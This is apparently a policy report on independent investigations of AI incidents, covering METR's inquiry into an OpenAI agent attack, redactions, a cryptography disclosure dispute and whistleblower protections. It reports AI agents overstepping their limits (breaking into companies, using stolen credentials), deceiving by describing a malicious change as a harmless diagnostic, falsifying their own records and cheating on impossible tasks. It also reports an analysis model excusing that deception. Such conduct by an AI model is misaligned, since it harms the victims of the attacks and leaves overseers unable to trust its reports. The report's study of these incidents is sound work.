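On the seventh question, the investigators concluded that ExploitGym contributed, largely through its impossible tasks. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. That is more than the 22% of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, so models may have passed some of the impossible tasks by cheating.

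### Analysis by a model that took part

The investigators did most of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They had little choice about using AI, because many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million words each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 40 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them.

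The results were often poor. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked this work where they could but often had to take it on trust.

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as a harmless diagnostic. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

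This weakness matters most for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people. The searches found only a few examples, and the misleading description was among the strongest. But a reader that excuses deception will report less of it. METR said it had not caught the model lying but might not have noticed if the model had lied. Better instructions reduced some of the errors, and the investigators argued they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

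Future investigators could reduce the problem by having a model from another company analyze the same transcripts, then reading the cases where the two models disagree. They could also test each model on planted examples of deception. Neither step would take long compared with the rest of the work, although the first would require the developer to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

### Falsified records

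The investigators found the falsified transcripts only on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. They found at least 96, or about 7%, but the true number is probably higher because they later found more cases that the new search had also missed.

All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests in which an agent replaced the result of a trivial command to see whether the method worked. METR argued that if agents had gone on to falsify their records extensively, there would probably also be some moderately serious cases, and it found none. That argument is fair, but it is weaker if an agent moved straight from a successful test to using the method in a well-hidden way.

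Investigators could settle more questions with records that the agents could not reach. They could pick a few hundred actions at random and compare the transcripts with network logs, or with the records of the companies that the agents attacked. The terms of the investigation at OpenAI gave the investigators no direct access to such logs. They also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it had not removed anything from the transcripts, though they saw no sign that it had.

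OpenAI's copy of the message board may also be incomplete or altered. Before OpenAI made the copy on July 20, agents had held administrator access that could have let them delete or change messages. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from the last few days before the copy was made.

### Redactions and goodwill

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but it agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. They could also state whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they were not allowed to describe, and they reported that it had not. OpenAI commented on more than confidential details, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

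METR said it might have been accommodating because its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns had influenced its judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but stood by its claims and conclusions.

This admission should make readers trust the investigators' honesty more, though they should be a little more cautious about what the report emphasizes. The numbers and quotations are probably sound, since OpenAI holds the same evidence and other people may examine it one day. Pressure could more easily influence how a criticism is worded or whether it goes in a footnote, and readers can't check for that. A company could reduce this pressure by signing the terms before it has an incident and committing to admit investigators whenever certain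 events occur, so that METR has less reason to worry that a harsh report would prevent it from doing another investigation.

### The critics' case

After the report came out, critics online objected that three people and six days were far too few to investigate such a complicated attack. They asked why the inquiry stopped at July 13, even though agents later took over more of OpenAI's own systems, and why it did not cover the causes of the behavior. Some argued that a report should not be called independent if the company could edit it and decline to invite its authors back.

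Most of this criticism concerns OpenAI's terms, and it is hard to dispute when it comes to the causes of the attack. The investigators could not run the main model, search its training data or examine how the agents had first learned to cooperate. They could report the reasons that agents gave, but not why training had produced agents that found those reasons convincing. The general case for independence also applies fully to a company that chooses the dates of an inquiry into its own failure.

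One critic argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they realized that the agents had begun cooperating before the period covered by the transcripts they had. Withdrawing might have embarrassed OpenAI into offering more. But the company did offer more when the investigators stayed and described the gaps, and without them the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the agents' motives. It was probably better to stay and state the limits prominently, which they largely did. Their title includes the word "brief", and the first page of the text states the scope.

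The report has some value despite OpenAI's control over it. It includes findings that OpenAI had little reason to want published, such as agents' success at falsifying their records, and it contradicted the company's first explanation of the attack. However, the people who did the work were more independent than the conditions they worked under.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to invite METR but appears to have allowed much more time. On August 31, a month after disclosing its first three break-ins, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was planning an independent review with METR. By September 9, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it had signed an agreement, initially for eight weeks, compared with the two days OpenAI had first planned.

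The inquiry was useful before it began, because preparing for it led Anthropic to discover its January break-in. The evidence should also be far easier to handle, because Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, which people can read in full without relying on another model. If METR can restart Claude Mythos 5 from the middle of its attack, as Anthropic did, it could test for itself whether the model really believed it was in a simulation.

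An eight-week period starting on September 9 would have ended on November 4, but METR does not appear to have published findings on the break-ins by early December. The agreement may have been extended, or the report may be waiting for review. Anthropic could help readers by stating when the inquiry will end and whether the company can prevent publication.

METR's other recent work at Anthropic shows that the terms can vary even between the same two organizations. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review but removed nothing. The reviewers expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

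METR had much deeper access when it estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

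The review based on a single document was published in full, while the one based on sensitive evidence had much of its best material redacted. This is probably because investigators with little access seldom learn anything a company needs to hide. A report without redactions is therefore not necessarily more informative, and readers should first look at what the investigators were able to see.

The UK AI Security Institute investigated Mythos 5's conduct in a test it had run itself, so it could find out what had happened without waiting for the developer. It published its first report on August 4 and a further report in October, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reported unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs. But the institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet, and Anthropic had developed the model, so both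 had a stake in the findings.

### Which access supports which conclusions

Investigators rarely get everything they ask for, so they need to know what they lose with each refusal. The table applies to any AI incident and uses the inquiry at OpenAI as its example.

| Access | Conclusions it allows | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts selected by the company | That certain events happened, but not how common they were | First two visits |
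| Nearly all transcripts, found by a stated rule | How common a behavior was and in what order events took place | Third visit, for July 7 to 13 |
| Full chains of thought | Which reasons agents wrote down, though these may not be the real causes | Yes |
| Logs that agents could not alter | Whether the transcripts are accurate | No direct access |
| Interviews with researchers | How the company built its tests and collected the evidence | Nine researchers |
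| Interviews with managers and records of their decisions | Why the company missed warnings or restarted a test | Outside the agreed questions |
| Running the models involved | Whether the behavior recurs, and which circumstances make it more likely | Not the research model |
| Searching the training data | How often training included or rewarded similar behavior | No |
| Retraining without part of the data | Whether that part caused the behavior | No |
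| Freedom to choose the dates | How the behavior began and whether it continued | No, OpenAI chose them |
| Freedom to publish without approval | Readers can judge the investigators' evidence and emphasis for themselves | Only for the general scope and terms |

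## Deciding what to withhold and protecting people who report

A company that gives investigators access still has to decide what everyone else may read. OpenAI, for example, allowed METR and Redwood to publish only 30 raw passages of its agents' reasoning. Some reasons for withholding information are good, but nearly all of them still allow a company to publish something. When a company withholds too much, the public may depend on employees or outside researchers to report problems, and those people can lose their jobs or be sued.

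### Reasons for withholding, and what a company can still publish

| Reason | Example | What the company can still release |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched vulnerability | A flaw that let agents out of a sandbox | The product's name and advice to users immediately; the details after a fix |
| Dangerous knowledge | Correct answers to a virology test | The score and the testing method; the full text to a trusted reader, such as a government institute |
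| Trade secrets | The mix of tasks used in training | A paraphrase or summary; the full text once the method is out of date |
| Privacy | Customer records that an agent copied | The number and type of records; full details to the people affected |
| Legal exposure | Emails about who approved a restart | Dates, decisions and affected systems, without the lawyers' advice |
| Embarrassment | An alert that staff dismissed | Everything |

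Some of these reasons for withholding information last longer than others. A software flaw is usually safe to describe once users have installed the fix, and a training method may lose its commercial value within a year. Instructions for making a virus more dangerous may never be safe to publish. A company that delays publication should name the date or event that will end the delay, because a delay without one can easily become permanent.

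A paraphrase preserves a fact but loses some of the evidence. One of OpenAI's agents wondered whether it was cheating and then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." A company could accurately say that the agent considered the rules and decided to continue, but this would make the agent sound more thoughtful than it was. It is safer for an outside investigator to write the paraphrase.

No company gives embarrassment as its reason for withholding information, so readers have to judge whether the stated reason is the real one. They can check whether the company publishes the same kind of detail when it is flattering. A developer that describes its training at length to explain a success can't easily claim that similar details about a failure are trade secrets.

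### METR's review of Anthropic's redactions

Readers can't judge a redaction without seeing the hidden text, but someone they trust can read it for them. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and asked it to comment publicly on the report's argument and the redactions.

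METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's redactions by considering what kind of material was removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, and whether Anthropic had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's. It also considered whether any of the redacted text affected METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of some internal research. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR agreed that these reasons applied to the redacted text and thought publishing it would have done little good or even some harm. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred.

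Two hidden items did matter to METR's conclusions: an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize this material. The final public version disclosed that Anthropic had shared the estimate and some of the details with METR, but it didn't include the estimate itself.

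METR's statement gives readers good reason to believe that the redactions did not hide anything of a completely different kind. Readers also learn from it that an outsider who had read the full text still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

The statement can't guarantee that the full text was correct. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the models to hide bad intentions in their chains of thought. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had only compared the redacted and full versions would probably have missed this.

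METR also could not directly verify the computing estimates. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to check whether the company had misrepresented anything, but it interviewed only one before publishing. A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to review METR's text before publication, though Anthropic made no changes.

METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the checklist answers. Other reviewers should make the same request, because it takes little effort and an employee who knows that an answer is false can object, but only if they feel safe doing so.

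### The dispute over cryptography findings

In December 2026, the public had to trust companies and the government on a much more urgent claim, that newly found weaknesses in widely used cryptography posed no immediate threat.

Anthropic had published similar research in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described better attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

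The later findings did affect systems in use. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect US government systems, issued a statement with two other federal offices. They wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but that these did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected algorithms. The NSA also called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

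The next day, the *New York Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it, according to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The NSA disputed these reports on December 8, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

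On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a pause, but they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. OpenAI may already have slowed this work on its own. Faisal cited a report that Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, told staff in mid-November to stop using its AI for mathematics that might break cryptography.

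Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supported careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but argued against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argued that people trust cryptography because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so the argument also suits her commercial interests.

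The companies' account supports Goldwasser, because if two teams found weaknesses separately, a third could too. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials had a different fear, that China could steal the work. A thief would get a finished method without having to discover it. That is a good reason to limit access to the findings, but a weaker one to stop looking for other weaknesses that defenders need to know about.

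### What the companies and the government could have released

Withholding the attack methods is easy to defend because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, so users can't install a patch and have to switch to different algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will take longer.

Whether to withhold the names of the affected algorithms is a harder question, because naming them would tell attackers where to look, but withholding them left everyone else to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of the guesses. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds that protect the web, were affected. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be in widely used elliptic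 curves. Schneier heard that one of those curves was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that are not yet practical.

Attackers can read the same clues, so the secrecy probably protects less than it appears to. It also has drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrencies plunged and that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat. Soghoian worries that panicked organizations will replace their encryption too quickly and knock important systems offline.

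The discovery dates would reveal much less about the attacks. They might give rivals a hint about how quickly the models are improving, but without the dates outsiders can't check whether the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly". VandeHei wrote that private discussions with the government had been going on since the summer. The companies could promise to publish the dates once most critical systems have switched.

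The most useful addition would be an independent review, like METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report. The government assessed the threat in consultation with the companies, which have a commercial interest in avoiding public alarm, and the NSA might want to use the weaknesses itself. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. The government could instead let a few independent cryptographers read the findings and say publicly, without naming an algorithm, whether they agree that there is no immediate threat and whether the official advice covers every affected system.

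### Whistleblowers in California

An independent reader can judge only what a company discloses, so some problems will become known only if an employee reports them. California's SB 53 gives legal protection to some employees who report problems.

Under the main rule, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, and may not punish one who does. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

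Under SB 53, covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects them when they report a catastrophic risk, even if the company has not broken the law, but protects other employees only when they report violations of SB 53. The institute considers the boundary between the two groups unclear. The act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk also applies to whistleblowers' reports of such risks.

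The table applies these rules to some invented cases.

| Report | Protected by SB 53? |
|---|---|
| A safety engineer tells the attorney general that an internal model could help cause mass deaths | Yes, if the engineer has reasonable cause to believe it |
| A salesperson reports the same danger, and the company has broken no law | Probably not |
| A salesperson reports that the company is violating its published safety framework | Yes, because this violates SB 53 |
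| A safety engineer reports that agents stole another company's data, with no risk of mass harm and no violation of SB 53 | Probably not |
| A safety engineer takes a warning to a newspaper | Not under the main rule, which does not list journalists |
| An engineer at an outside firm that builds the company's tests reports any of these | No |

The last case matters because developers rely on outside firms for some of their most dangerous tests. Irregular, for example, built the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies. According to the California Assembly's analysis, amendments to the bill removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

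Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Under the text published by FindLaw, covered employees can use it if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, and the company must provide monthly updates on its response. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that officers and directors must receive the reports and responses at least quarterly, unless the employee has accused them of wrongdoing. This could help with warnings like those from the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring, because directors would also hear about them, although the law can't make directors act.

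An employee who sues successfully can recover attorney's fees, according to the California Legislature. Few engineers could otherwise afford a long lawsuit against a company with billions of dollars.

### The federal bill and company policies

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) explains that the bill would protect people who take warnings about AI to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. The bill would extend protection beyond California, and Congress would be a useful place to take warnings that state officials lack the expertise to assess.

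The Senate Judiciary Committee announced that 22 groups supported the bill and blamed restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for discouraging employees from speaking out. As of June 2026, however, the bill had not moved since the day Grassley introduced it, when it was referred to a Senate committee. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends.

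Companies also have their own whistleblowing policies. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, found in *Call on AI Companies* that five of the six companies it examined had not published theirs as of mid-2025. The exception, OpenAI, published its policy only after public criticism of agreements that restricted what former employees could say about the company. AIWI also asked companies to publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve them and how many employees complain of retaliation.

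Publishing a reporting policy would be easy and would reveal few secrets. It would also help employees who are reluctant to ask about reporting because asking could attract attention. One insider told AIWI that asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. The outcome figures would be more informative but harder to interpret, since a low number of reports could mean that a company has few problems or that its employees are afraid to report them.

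### Safe harbor for outside researchers

SB 53's whistleblower rules do not protect outside researchers, who can sometimes find problems without a company's help. Transluce, for example, found traces of OpenAI's agents in data on the open web. But to test a public model's safeguards, a researcher usually has to try to get around them, which may violate the company's terms of use. The company could close the researcher's account or sue.

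A safe harbor is a promise not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. For example, they might have to use their own accounts, stop if they reach somebody else's data, and give the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. The promise should cover account bans as well as lawsuits, because a researcher without access can't continue the work.

In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing the researcher's account. It covers research on security flaws, so it may give less protection to someone who tests whether a model deceives its users. Researchers therefore still depend heavily on what each company promises.

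### Voluntary reports as evidence of fault

Fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from reporting their own mistakes. AI rules could follow CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents, and keep a company's report out of court while leaving the underlying facts available. Suppose a developer voluntarily reports that an agent deleted a customer's records after staff dismissed an alert. The customer could not show the report to a jury, but could still demand the alert log and question the staff.

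US courts already treat repairs in much the same way. If a shop fixes a broken stair after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent. Otherwise the shop would have a reason to leave the stair broken.

California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public records requests, but these exemptions alone do not keep a company's admissions out of a lawsuit. CIRCIA's protection is stronger, but it would cover only reports made under that law. A company that volunteers information about a near miss today therefore takes a legal risk that a competitor can avoid by not reporting.

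### Does protection shield negligence?

Critics can reasonably object that such limits protect careless companies. This objection applies mainly to limits on evidence and immunity from penalties, because whistleblower rules and researcher safe harbors mostly expose carelessness. Immunity can exclude crimes, as it does for pilots, who can avoid a penalty by reporting an accidental violation to NASA.

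AI rules could include similar exceptions for crimes, deliberate falsehoods and gross negligence. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and gross negligence is an extreme failure, such as ignoring an obvious danger. Suppose a company reports that it restarted a test after an agent took control of a server. The company should keep its protection if its engineers had closed every hole they could find and reasonably thought the system was safe. It should lose that protection if its managers knew that agents were still attacking outsiders and restarted the test to meet a release date.

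The exception for gross negligence can discourage reporting. Companies can't always predict how a court will judge their conduct, so their lawyers may advise silence if a report could later be used against them. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring a judge to find gross negligence from other evidence before anyone can use the report in court.

Protection for employees should also be separate from protection for their company. An engineer who promptly admits giving an agent the wrong password could be safe from dismissal while the company still has to compensate the victims. Some victims would still find it harder to prove valid claims if they couldn't use the company's report. But if fear of a lawsuit had kept the company silent, those victims might never have learned that an AI agent was involved.
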